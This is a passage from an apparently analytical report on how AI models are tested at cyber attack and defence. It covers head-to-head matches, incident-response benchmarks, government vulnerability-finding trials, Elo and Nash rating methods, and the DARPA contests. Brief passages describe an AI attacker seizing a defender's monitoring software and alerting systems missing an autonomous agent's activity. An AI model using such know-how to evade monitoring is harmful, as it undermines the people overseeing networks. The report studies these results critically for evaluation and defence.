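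To compare attack with defence, they used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sides had the same underlying success rate. For 25 patches against 13 intrusions, that probability is 1.9%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Under the two stricter definitions of defence that include a patch, it is 81% (11 against 13) and 21% (7 against 13), so neither gap is significant.

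The test treats all the results as independent, but both teams in a match had the same machine and the same model, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did. Balassone and colleagues argue that ignoring the pairing makes their test more cautious. That is true for the link between attack and defence on one machine, but ignoring the similarity between the teams makes the test less cautious. Treating each match as one observation and randomly swapping its attack and defence totals produces a gap this large about 5% of the time. The defenders' lead is therefore statistically borderline even on the definition that favours them.

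The stricter results don't show that the two sides are equal either. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack. The 54.3% and 28.3% also measure different tasks, and fixing one flaw with administrator access is presumably easier than breaking in from outside.

Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the scaffold both teams used. The paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders. This gives the authors a reason to favour a finding that AI defence works. To their credit, they published the stricter definitions, which undercut that finding, and fixed their statistical plan before collecting data. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches weren't fully autonomous.

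The model's age is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the results now, because Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. The matches were also short. They lasted 15 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took about 60 times as long. The study is good evidence that the definition of defence can change whether models appear better at attack or defence, but weak evidence about which one current models are better at. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025.

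### Benchmarks of incident response

Besides patching, defenders have to respond to intrusions by finding out what the attacker did, removing every way back in, and restoring the service. In March 2026, *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark* argued that existing tests covered single defence tasks and that no combination of them would measure this whole process.

In July, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer with *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud servers, then gave agents a copy of each server's disk and the alerts from its security software. The agents had to report what had happened and write a repair plan. Only 30 to 40% of the attackers' actions had triggered an alert, and the rest had left nothing but traces on the disk.

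Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 23 models, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. Its average excludes one server that it refused to work on. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Models often gave the right first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but then left out replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked.

No model fully handled any of the ten servers, and for a defender this matters more than the averages. If an intruder leaves three ways back into Marlow's network and the agent closes two, the agent scores about 67% but the intruder can still get in. The agents also never carried out their plans, so the scores can't show how much downtime the repairs would cause. Three of the tested AI models graded the reports.

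*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents 31 questions about the logs of two staged intrusions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. It still earned 50.0% without the logs or any tools, probably because the exercise had been public since 2017. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1% with the logs and 18.4% without them, so its score is much better evidence that it can investigate.

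Kassianik and colleagues also found that a higher spending limit didn't always help as much with the logs as with attack puzzles. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt took DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.3% on the puzzles but left it at 73.0% on the logs. They suggest that an agent that has already missed the key evidence spends the extra money on more searches in the wrong place. GPT-5.5, however, gained 6.9 points on the logs and only 2.6 on the puzzles.

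The questions help an investigator a lot, because they reveal that an attack took place and roughly what to look for. A test by Simbian, a security vendor, uses real logs without prepared questions, and SecurityBrief US reports that models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders on it. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject, but the result fits SecRespond, where agents followed up alerts well and did much worse at finding what the alerts did not cover.

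### AI in real defence

Most of the evidence from real systems is about finding flaws before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the institute's cloud platform with no real data in it. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's work. AISI compared a coding agent that read the source code, an autonomous agent that probed the running system, and a security expert who directed a model and approved each action.

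Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of these flaws were less serious than the model claimed, or impossible to exploit. The most experienced engineers had to check them, so the method that seemed to need the least staff time ended up needing the most. The other two methods both found a real flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. One model found it using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

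The exercise also tested the alarms AISI used on its live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. These gaps in detection are arguably more worrying than the flaws, since AISI could fix those, and an evaluator who counted only flaws would have missed them.

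The British government ran a larger trial in June 2026, described in the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Teams from nine government organisations held weekly sessions in which they used frontier models to search their public code. Over a month they recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious findings could have let outsiders bypass logins, see private data or run their own commands. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

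The £32 leaves out staff time, which AISI's exercise suggests may be the larger cost. One team passed each finding through six AI stages that challenged one another's conclusions, and then a person checked every line. Other safeguards already covered some of the findings, and the centre doesn't say how many of the 407 were critical or how many false reports the teams threw out. It warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because people still have to prioritise each finding, then review and install the fix. The trial is strong evidence that current models find real flaws cheaply in working government code, but it can't show how many intrusions this prevented.

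The work had grown by October, when TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that two government pilot programmes had helped find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

There is much less evidence about agents that respond to live attacks. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's agent that crashes a machine causes the harm it was meant to prevent, while an attacker loses little from a crash. The US Army has agents working on part of its network under human supervision, but The Vanguard USA reports that the army is still deciding which actions they may take on their own.

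### Putting active defenders into ranges

Most attack tests have the opposite gap, with nobody defending the target. RAND argues that tests now need active defenders, since agents are close to solving every task with a passive target. It also points out that testing only attack leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

In April 2026, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy still had only automated protection.

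RAND acknowledges that such tests cost far more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A skilled team can even reverse the order of two attackers, as in this invented example:

| Defender | Agent X succeeds | Agent Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% |
| Marlow's contractor | 70% | 50% |
| Expert team, day and night | 10% | 40% |

System X is fast and noisy, while system Y is slower and quieter. An evaluator who tests them only against the contractor will rate X as stronger, while one who uses the expert team will favour Y. Reporting that a system was "tested against active defenders" without describing those defenders is about as uninformative as calling a network "hardened" without listing its protections.

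The evaluator can limit the problem by testing every attacker against the same defenders, who should differ in skill, and by including runs with no defender. Human defenders also learn between runs. By the fifth attack on the same network, a team knows which alarms matter, so the fifth attacker faces a better defender than the first did. Mixing the attackers' runs in random order spreads the advantage of going early among them, and an occasional shift with no attack shows how often the team raises a false alarm.

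Even a modest design is expensive. Testing two attackers against two human teams, with ten runs per pairing, takes 40 runs. At 15 hours per run, the teams would be on duty for a total of 600 hours. An AI defender costs less and doesn't remember earlier runs if the evaluator resets it. But it has a skill level too, and its starting conditions affect the result as much as an attacker's do. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI attackers against an AI defender that had administrator passwords, a full description of the network and, on one platform, a 30-minute head start.

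## Matching systems against each other and ranking them

When the attacker and the defender are both AI systems, an evaluator can set two rivals against each other instead of comparing their scores on separate tests. The result may surprise anyone who has seen only the scores. Take two invented systems, X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into an undefended network | 70% | 50% |
| Stops a standard attacker | 90% | 75% |
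| Breaks into a network that the other is defending | 20% | 30% |

X scores higher than Y on separate tests of attack and defense, but Y wins when the two are matched against each other. X breaks in mainly through websites, which Y guards well. Y attacks through unpatched services, and X is slow to patch. The defense test didn't reveal this weakness because its standard attacker used stolen passwords, which X handles better than Y does.

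A result on one network may not carry over to another. *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh and Sinha, 2026) compared attackers trained by trial and error with attackers built on language models, all facing automated defenders. On a small network, the trial-and-error attacker succeeded 78.5% of the time and the best language model 18.0%. On a network of 1,010 machines, the trial-and-error attacker never succeeded, while a language model specialised in security succeeded 55.0% of the time.

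### Running a match

In an attack-defence contest, both systems attack and defend at the same time. Alternatively, one system attacks while the other defends, and then they swap roles on a fresh copy of the network.

Both sides need identical target machines, or the side with the weaker one starts at a disadvantage. This makes the contest less realistic, because an agent that finds a flaw in its own machine also learns how to break into its opponent's, which is rarely true of two real companies.

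Swapping sides cancels advantages that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Suppose X and Y are equally strong, but whichever starts first wins 60% of their matches. If X always starts first, it will look stronger, but if each starts first half the time, they will win equally often. In their 23 attack-defence matches, Balassone and colleagues neither randomised nor balanced the order of the agents, which they list as a possible source of error.

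The evaluator should also set both a token limit and a time limit, because a time limit alone favours the faster system and a token limit alone ignores speed. The evaluator should then run repeated matches for each pairing on many different machines, resetting both systems after each match so that neither retains information from it.

### Twenty-minute matches in CAIBench

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, ran matches between models on ten machines ranging from very easy to very hard. Each team had 20 minutes per machine and used one agent to attack and another to defend. One team always ran on alias1, a security model from Alias Robotics, the company behind this benchmark and the 23 earlier matches.

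| alias1 against | Machines won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

On two sets of single tasks, alias1 had scored higher than GPT-5 (67% to 58% and 31% to 28%), yet GPT-5 won more machines. The separate scores seem to have failed to predict the match, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 31% and 28% is about one task out of 35. If the two models were equally good, six decisive results would split 4 to 2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time.

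The scoring rule also makes the results hard to interpret. A team earned 100 points for capturing a user's flag, 200 for the administrator's, and 13 for each minute its own service passed every check. It lost 5 points for each minute of failure. A team that did nothing could collect about 260 points if its opponent left the service running. A team that captured a user's flag but broke its own service for ten minutes would get only 180 (100 + 130 − 50). Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report few successful attacks and frequent service failures, so many results probably depended more on uptime than on break-ins.

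They also matched alias1, running in the company's own scaffold, against four other coding agents. They report that it scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. But that figure compares alias1's best scores from four matches with each opponent's scores from one. The matches used only two machines, the same very easy ones on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5. Shares of points within each match are a fairer comparison. Alias1 took about 57% of the points against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, its strongest opponents, or 1.3 times as many as they did.

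### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), another study led by Alias Robotics, used larger networks and gave each system only one role. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and then the attacker had about five and a half hours. The study ran each combination of network, hacking group and defender once, for a total of 20 runs.

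| Network | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 5 of 5 compromised, 4.6 machines lost on average | 5 of 5 compromised, 9.8 machines lost on average |
| Military | 5 of 5 defended, no machines lost | 4 defended and 1 draw, 2 machines lost in one run |

All ten enterprise runs ended in compromise. Of the ten military runs, nine counted as defended and one as a draw, in which an attack crashed the range's console. The defender lost two machines on the military network, both after its session had ended.

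The study's labels don't quite follow its own criteria. An attack counts as a compromise if it gains control of the domain or spreads to at least three machines, and as defended if the attacker holds no more than one. Two machines falls between these thresholds, but the study counted one enterprise attack that took only two, both firewalls, as a compromise and the military attack that took two as defended. If we call both undecided, attackers still won nine of the ten enterprise runs and none of the military ones.

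These results are better evidence about the networks than about the defenders. Without any defender, an AI attacker had earlier needed about 4 hours to take over the enterprise network and about 48 to take over the military one. In five and a half hours, an attacker would probably have failed to take over the military network even without a defender. In one of the military runs that counted as defended, the defender never noticed the attack. Balassone and colleagues give most of the credit to the barriers between parts of the network. On the enterprise network, changing the preset passwords on security tools before the attack helped most. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring software.

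The study concludes that the two defending models achieved the same strategic results. But one network was too easy for the attacker and the other too hard, so wins and losses could not have shown which model defended better. The number of machines lost is more informative. Opus 4.6 lost fewer than alias2-mini against each of the five imitated groups on the enterprise network. If the models were equally good defenders, one of them would do better in all five comparisons only about one time in 16. This suggests that Opus 4.6 is the better defender, though five comparisons are too few to be sure. The study can't show which model would win a full match, because alias2-mini never attacked.

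Alias Robotics sells AI security systems, and both studies use its models and scaffolds. It supplies alias2-mini to governments and other defenders, so it benefits from a finding that the model does as well as Opus 4.6. The 2026 paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. The company published enough detail for readers to find the problems above, but an independent group should repeat the matches before anyone uses them to choose a product.

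### What a few runs can show

The later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, and the earlier version finished it in three of ten. These were too few runs to show that the later version was better. Fisher's exact test counts the ways to distribute the nine successes among the twenty runs. The later version gets six or more successes in 31,060 of the 167,960 ways, and three or fewer in another 31,060. Together these are 37% of the total, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

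However, a p-value of 0.37 is not evidence that the versions are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in favour of the earlier version to 60 points in favour of the later one.

Perfect records need similar care. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. To find the lowest success rate that this supports with 95% confidence (a one-sided bound), we look for the rate p at which 12 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

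p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.78

The record therefore supports a success rate above about 78%. When every run fails, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate, which the 3/n rule approximates.

| Runs | If all succeed, the true rate is probably at least | If none succeed, the true rate is probably at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
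| 59 | 95% | 5% |

An attacker that succeeds a quarter of the time could still fail all ten military runs. Such limits on the success rate hold only if the runs are independent and use the same network and budget.

Ranking two similar systems takes far more matches than either Alias Robotics study ran. If one system would win 80% of decisive matches against the other, an evaluator needs about 20 decisive matches to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it would win only 60%, the evaluator needs about 200. Draws raise the total further. At the 2025 study's rate of 12 draws in 23 matches, an evaluator would need to run about 400 matches to get 200 decisive ones.

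### The payoff matrix

With three or more systems, the evaluator can collect the results in a payoff matrix. The entry in row i and column j, written P(i beats j), is the share of matches that system i wins against system j. A draw can count as half a win for each side, so that the two entries for a pair always add up to 100%. Here is a matrix for three invented systems:

| | against A | against B | against C |
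|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – |

A is the natural choice for first place because it beats both of the others. B comes second and C last.

The matrix grows quickly as systems are added. Ten systems make 45 pairings, so an evaluator who wants 200 decisive matches per pairing needs 9,000 in total. Many evaluators therefore give each system a single rating and use the ratings to predict match results, including for pairings that were never played.

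### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive strength s and predicts:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A system with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of their matches. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses a rating r instead:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))

The two formulas are equivalent if s = 10^(r/400). Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

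Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the rule for updating a rating after each match:

new r_i = old r_i + K · (S − P(i beats j))

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a system gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent, but only about 3 for beating one rated 400 points lower. This rule suits chess players because they improve and decline. For AI systems that don't change between matches, it is better to fit all the ratings at once by finding those that make the recorded results most probable, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes.

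Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every rating doesn't change them. A rating of 1,600 in one laboratory's tests therefore can't be compared with 1,600 in another's unless some systems took part in both. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) solved this problem by setting perfect play to zero, but nobody has a perfect attacker or defender to use as a reference.

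The formulas also assume that odds multiply. In CAIBench, if ties count as half a win, GPT-5 scored 60% against alias1 (odds of 1.5 to 1) and alias1 scored 55% against Claude Sonnet 4 (odds of 1.22 to 1). Multiplying the odds gives 1.83 to 1, so an Elo rating would predict that GPT-5 scores 65% against Claude Sonnet 4. CAIBench never matched those two against each other, so its results can't test the prediction.

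*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) showed that Elo can put systems in the wrong order even when one of them beats all the others. The matrix above is an example. If each pair plays equally often, fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A, because B wins so many matches against C. The ratings then predict that B beats A 61% of the time, although A wins 55% of their matches.

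### Cycles

Sometimes no ranking is correct. Suppose system A attacks through websites, which system B defends poorly. B attacks with stolen passwords, which system C defends poorly against, and C attacks through unpatched services, which A defends poorly. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% |
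| B | 40% | – | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – |

If system A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, Elo ratings cannot represent the results. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, so A would have to be 70 points above B, B 70 above C, and C 70 above A, which is impossible. If each pair plays equally often, every system wins half of its matches overall, so the fitted ratings are equal. They predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, which is off by 10 percentage points.

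The error is larger if one pairing is missing. If A never meets C, the ratings put A 141 points above C and predict that A would win 69% of their matches, but it would actually win 40%.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce a matrix of win probabilities exactly only if, for any three systems, the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A multiply to 1. In this cycle they multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4, so Elo cannot reproduce the results exactly.

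Cycles also occur between real programs. In results for the board game Go that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, one version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time. The second version won every game against a rival program, Zen, but Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Predictions from Elo ratings had the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that cycles also appear in the results of human chess players, for whom Elo designed his system. Cyber systems have to attack and defend in many different ways, so cycles seem at least as likely among them. CAIBench can't show whether there are any, because two of its three models were never matched against each other.

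### Nash averaging

Ratings also depend on which systems take part. Suppose someone enters a second copy of C in the cycle above. B now usually beats two of its three opponents, while A usually loses to two of its three. B's Elo rating is then about 35 points higher than A's, even though A still beats B 60% of the time. A company could therefore raise its product's rating by entering several versions of a system that the product beats.

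Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. Imagine two managers who each choose a system to enter in a match, without knowing the other's choice. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities they like. They are in a Nash equilibrium if neither can do better on average by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one whose probabilities are spread most evenly across the systems. Each system's score is its average log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the odds) against an opponent drawn with those probabilities.

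In the cycle, the managers choose A, B and C each a third of the time, and all three systems score zero. With a second copy of C, the two copies share C's third and the scores stay at zero. In the earlier matrix, where A beats both others, the managers always choose A, so A rightly comes first.

The method has several limits:

- **It doesn't predict matches.** Three equal scores in the cycle correctly show that no system is best overall, but they hide the fact that A usually beats B.
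- **It can ignore large differences.** In the earlier matrix, B and C tie for second place because each wins 45% of its matches against A. B's 95% record against C counts for nothing.
- **A small change can shift the result abruptly.** Suppose A beats B as often as B beats C, and A wins just under half of its matches against C. The managers then choose A and C about equally often. If A wins just over half, they choose only A. With few matches, a single result could make that difference.
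- **Perfect records break the calculation.** The log-odds of a system that wins every match are infinite. The evaluator has to adjust the results, for example by adding half a win to each side, and the adjustment can affect the scores.

Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the results depend on the quality of the data, and that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. A company like Marlow Freight, which worries about ordinary criminals, may care more about common attackers than about those the method selects.

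Another solution is to give each system extra numbers that describe how its style interacts with others'. Balduzzi and colleagues did this for the three Go programs and predicted the right favourite in every pairing. Bertrand and colleagues use two numbers per system. But estimating more numbers requires more matches, and the cyber matches run so far are too few even for ordinary ratings.

### Reporting a ranking

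An evaluator who wants to publish a ranking could proceed as follows:

1. Before the first match, publish the versions, scaffolds, targets, head starts, budget, clock and scoring rule, including how draws count. State who is paying for the test and who sells any of the systems.
2. Match every system against every other on as many different machines as possible, and swap sides on each machine.
3. Publish the wins, draws and losses for every pairing, with confidence intervals. Report break-ins and uptime separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.
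4. Fit the ratings and compare their predictions with the actual result of each pairing.
5. For every three systems, multiply the odds around the loop. If the product differs from 1 by more than chance would explain, publish the matrix and don't rely on a single list.
6. Merge systems that are nearly copies of each other, then leave out each remaining system in turn and fit the ratings again. Report any change in the order.
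7. Rank one system above another only where the matches support it, and let the rest share a place. On the evidence from CAIBench, GPT-5, alias1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would all share first place.

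## Two contests in which every team had equal hardware

Ranking rivals by their hardware is less expensive than running matches between them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has held two contests that come close to testing whether such a ranking is accurate, because every finalist received the same computing resources. DARPA had other aims, so these are natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than a researcher hold one factor constant. If hardware largely determined strength, the finalists should have done about equally well.

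### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven automatic systems had to find, exploit and patch flaws in software they had never seen, with no help once play began. The systems predated today's kind of language model and relied heavily on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash.

Each system ran on its own rack of 64 computers. According to Advanced HPC, which supplied the racks, every computer had two 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and two 1 TB disks, which gave each team 128 processors and 16 TB of memory. All seven finalists also used the same open-source fuzzer.

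Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, explains the rules from the point of view of the team that came third. The final lasted 95 rounds of at least five minutes, and the organisers introduced 82 target programs along the way. Every system started with identical copies of each program. It could patch its own copy and submit exploits against its rivals' copies. The organisers then scored each program in each round:

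score = availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down.
- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program that round, and 1 otherwise.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system exploited. Hitting two of the six gave 1.33.

According to *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2017), a perfect system would score 400 per program in each round. A system that did nothing would score 200, or 100 if a rival had a working exploit.

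Submitting a patch took the program offline for one round, and the team usually lost about 200 points as a result. It lost only 100 for each round of successful attacks on an unpatched program. A patch was therefore worth submitting only if it would prevent more than two rounds of successful attacks.

Team Shellphish published the final scores and also estimated the score of an imaginary entry that never attacked or patched anything.

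| System | Final score | Flags captured | Programs it exploited | Programs on which it lost flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| *Imaginary entry that did nothing* | *255,678* | *0* | *0* | *–* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
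| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Most of every score came from leaving the programs running, so the fact that the winner scored only 14% more than the last-placed system is weak evidence that equal hardware makes rivals equally strong. Five of the seven systems scored less than the imaginary entry would have. That estimate is approximate, because it assumes that rivals would have launched the same attacks against the imaginary entry, but the basic problem is clear from the scoring formula. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites this case as a warning that reducing security to a single number can encourage bad security practice. The flag counts, which differ by a factor of 18, are a better guide to attacking ability.

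Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's system, captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest programs, but came third. It patched almost every program as early as it could, and lost about 17,000 points from the resulting downtime alone. Team Shellphish calculates that it would have come second if it had never patched anything, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking it. Team Shellphish acknowledges that other teams could make similar claims about how they might have done better.

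Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won even though a bug left it offline for most of the second half. It captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds. Under most scoring rules such an outage would have been disastrous, but in this contest an idle system still collected 100 or 200 points per program in every round.

The organisers' measurements added some luck to the scores. In a program's first round nobody could have patched it yet, so all seven systems should have had the same availability, but their averages ranged from 98.2% to 99.9%. Team Shellphish calculates that if the luckiest and unluckiest teams had swapped measurements, the gap between their scores would have changed by 3.2%. That is more than the gap between any two adjacent teams from second to sixth place, so the order of those five systems is weak evidence of which was stronger.

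After the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference, against 14 human teams. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that it would come last (DARPA, 2016), and it did. Mayhem scored 72,047, compared with 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the tournament's organiser, LegitBS (2016). Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Shellphish's human players finished ahead of Mayhem, in tenth place, although their own system had lost to it.

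### The AI Cyber Challenge of 2025

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, added language models and used real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the organisers' records and the code of all seven finalists. The finalists had advanced from a semifinal with 42 teams, and Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025. During the final, the teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud compute and $50,000 on credits for commercial language models.

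The 48 scored projects came from 24 code bases, including curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written for the contest. The contest tested how well the systems found and repaired flaws. Unlike in an attack-defence contest, the systems worked separately and never attacked one another.

| Team | Background | Approach |
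|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Universities and Samsung Research | Many independent ways of finding flaws, and eight patching agents |
| Trail of Bits | Industry | Fixed workflows, with language models only where ordinary tools fell short |
| Theori | Industry | Language-model agents in charge of most of the work |
| Fuzzing Brain | Academic | A simple design with 23 separate strategies; AI wrote over 90% of the code |
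| Shellphish | Academic | The widest range of techniques, in 53 components |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | Mainly traditional fuzzing, with language models in support |
| Lacrosse | Industry | Several language models in parallel or as backups for one another |

The organisers scored each project as follows:

1. A system earned 1 to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, 3 to 6 for a patch that fixed one without breaking the software, and 0.5 to 1 for correctly judging whether a report from a code scanner was genuine.
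2. Speed determined the exact number. An immediate submission earned full points, and a last-minute one earned half.
3. Linking findings about the same flaw, such as a triggering input and its patch, earned up to 7 more points. A wrong link could cost up to 7.
4. The organisers multiplied the project's total by an accuracy multiplier, which was lower for systems that made many wrong submissions.
5. They added up the results for all the projects.

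The accuracy penalty was close to zero for a system that was right 90% of the time, 6% for one that was right half the time, and 13% at an accuracy of 40%. These figures fit a simple formula, where a is the share of submissions that were correct:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − a)⁴

A system with 10 points on a project would keep about 9.4 at 50% accuracy, 8.7 at 40% and 5.9 at 20%. Wrong guesses therefore lowered the score substantially only when they far outnumbered correct ones.

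Zhang and colleagues report these scores and spending:

| Team | Final score | Cloud compute | Model credits | Total spent | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 5.5 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 6.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.0 |
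| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.4 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.6 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.2 |

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than Trail of Bits and about 41 times as much as Lacrosse. Theori scored the most points per dollar, at 0.0066 compared with 0.0038 for Team Atlanta. But the contest didn't reward saving money, so teams had good reason to keep spending even if each extra dollar earned fewer points. Theori and Trail of Bits also stopped scoring early, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed as efficient on the later projects.

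### What decided the result

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the projects in seven phases. Trail of Bits was competitive early on but scored little after the third phase, and Theori faded after the fourth. The most likely cause is a third-phase project based on Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. The project needed about 1 TB of disk space once compiled, so a system that managed its disks badly could fill them and crash. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

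Smaller faults also reduced scores heavily. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug was second only to Team Atlanta's at triggering flaws, but a bug in submitting patches left it with 14.2 points for patching, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0. Even Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every project from one Java code base.

Without penalties, Theori would have taken second place ahead of Trail of Bits. But only 32% of its patches were correct, and it lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier, finishing 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

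To see how much of this was due to technique, Zhang and colleagues ran much simpler tools on the same flaws in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Claude Code patched 33 of them when the testers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. The researchers estimate that a system using only such basic methods could have finished in the top three if it had been reliable. That is plausible, though the laboratory tests avoided the scheduling and disk problems that defeated several finalists. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, so more advanced techniques did help.

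Many of the study's contributors belonged to Team Atlanta, which helped to fund it and benefits from an emphasis on reliability because its own system kept running. The claim that failures mattered a great deal is still well supported, since three of the losing teams described serious faults in their own systems, and the contributors also included organisers and members of two other finalists. It is less clear how much each failure affected the results, because the records often don't show whether a system missed a flaw through lack of ability or because part of it had crashed.

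The choice of model seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if the system divided the work into small, well-defined steps. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), the report by the winner, Team Atlanta, lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as Trail of Bits' models, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o as Team Atlanta's. Trail of Bits processed 13.2 billion tokens at about $1.60 per million, and Team Atlanta processed 4.7 billion at about $6.20 per million. The report suggests that the stronger models may have helped Team Atlanta win. The scores can't show whether they did, because Trail of Bits lost most of the later phases, probably because of a full disk.

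The scoring rules also affected which systems looked strong. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the same system had produced an input that triggered the flaw. Suppose system F triggers 60 of 100 flaws and patches 40 of them. System R triggers only 30 but can patch 50, because it recognises some flaws that it can't trigger. Under the semifinal rule, F gets credit for 40 patches and R for at most 30. In the final, the organisers tested patches against the triggering inputs from all the teams, so R would lead 50 to 40.

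In practice, three finalists patched flaws in one program without having triggered them, which would have earned them nothing in the semifinal. A team good at repairing flaws could therefore have been eliminated in the semifinal because it was poor at finding them.

### Testing the argument from equal endowments

All the finalists in each contest had the same resources, but their results were very different. There are several reasons to doubt that this shows rivals shouldn't be ranked by hardware.

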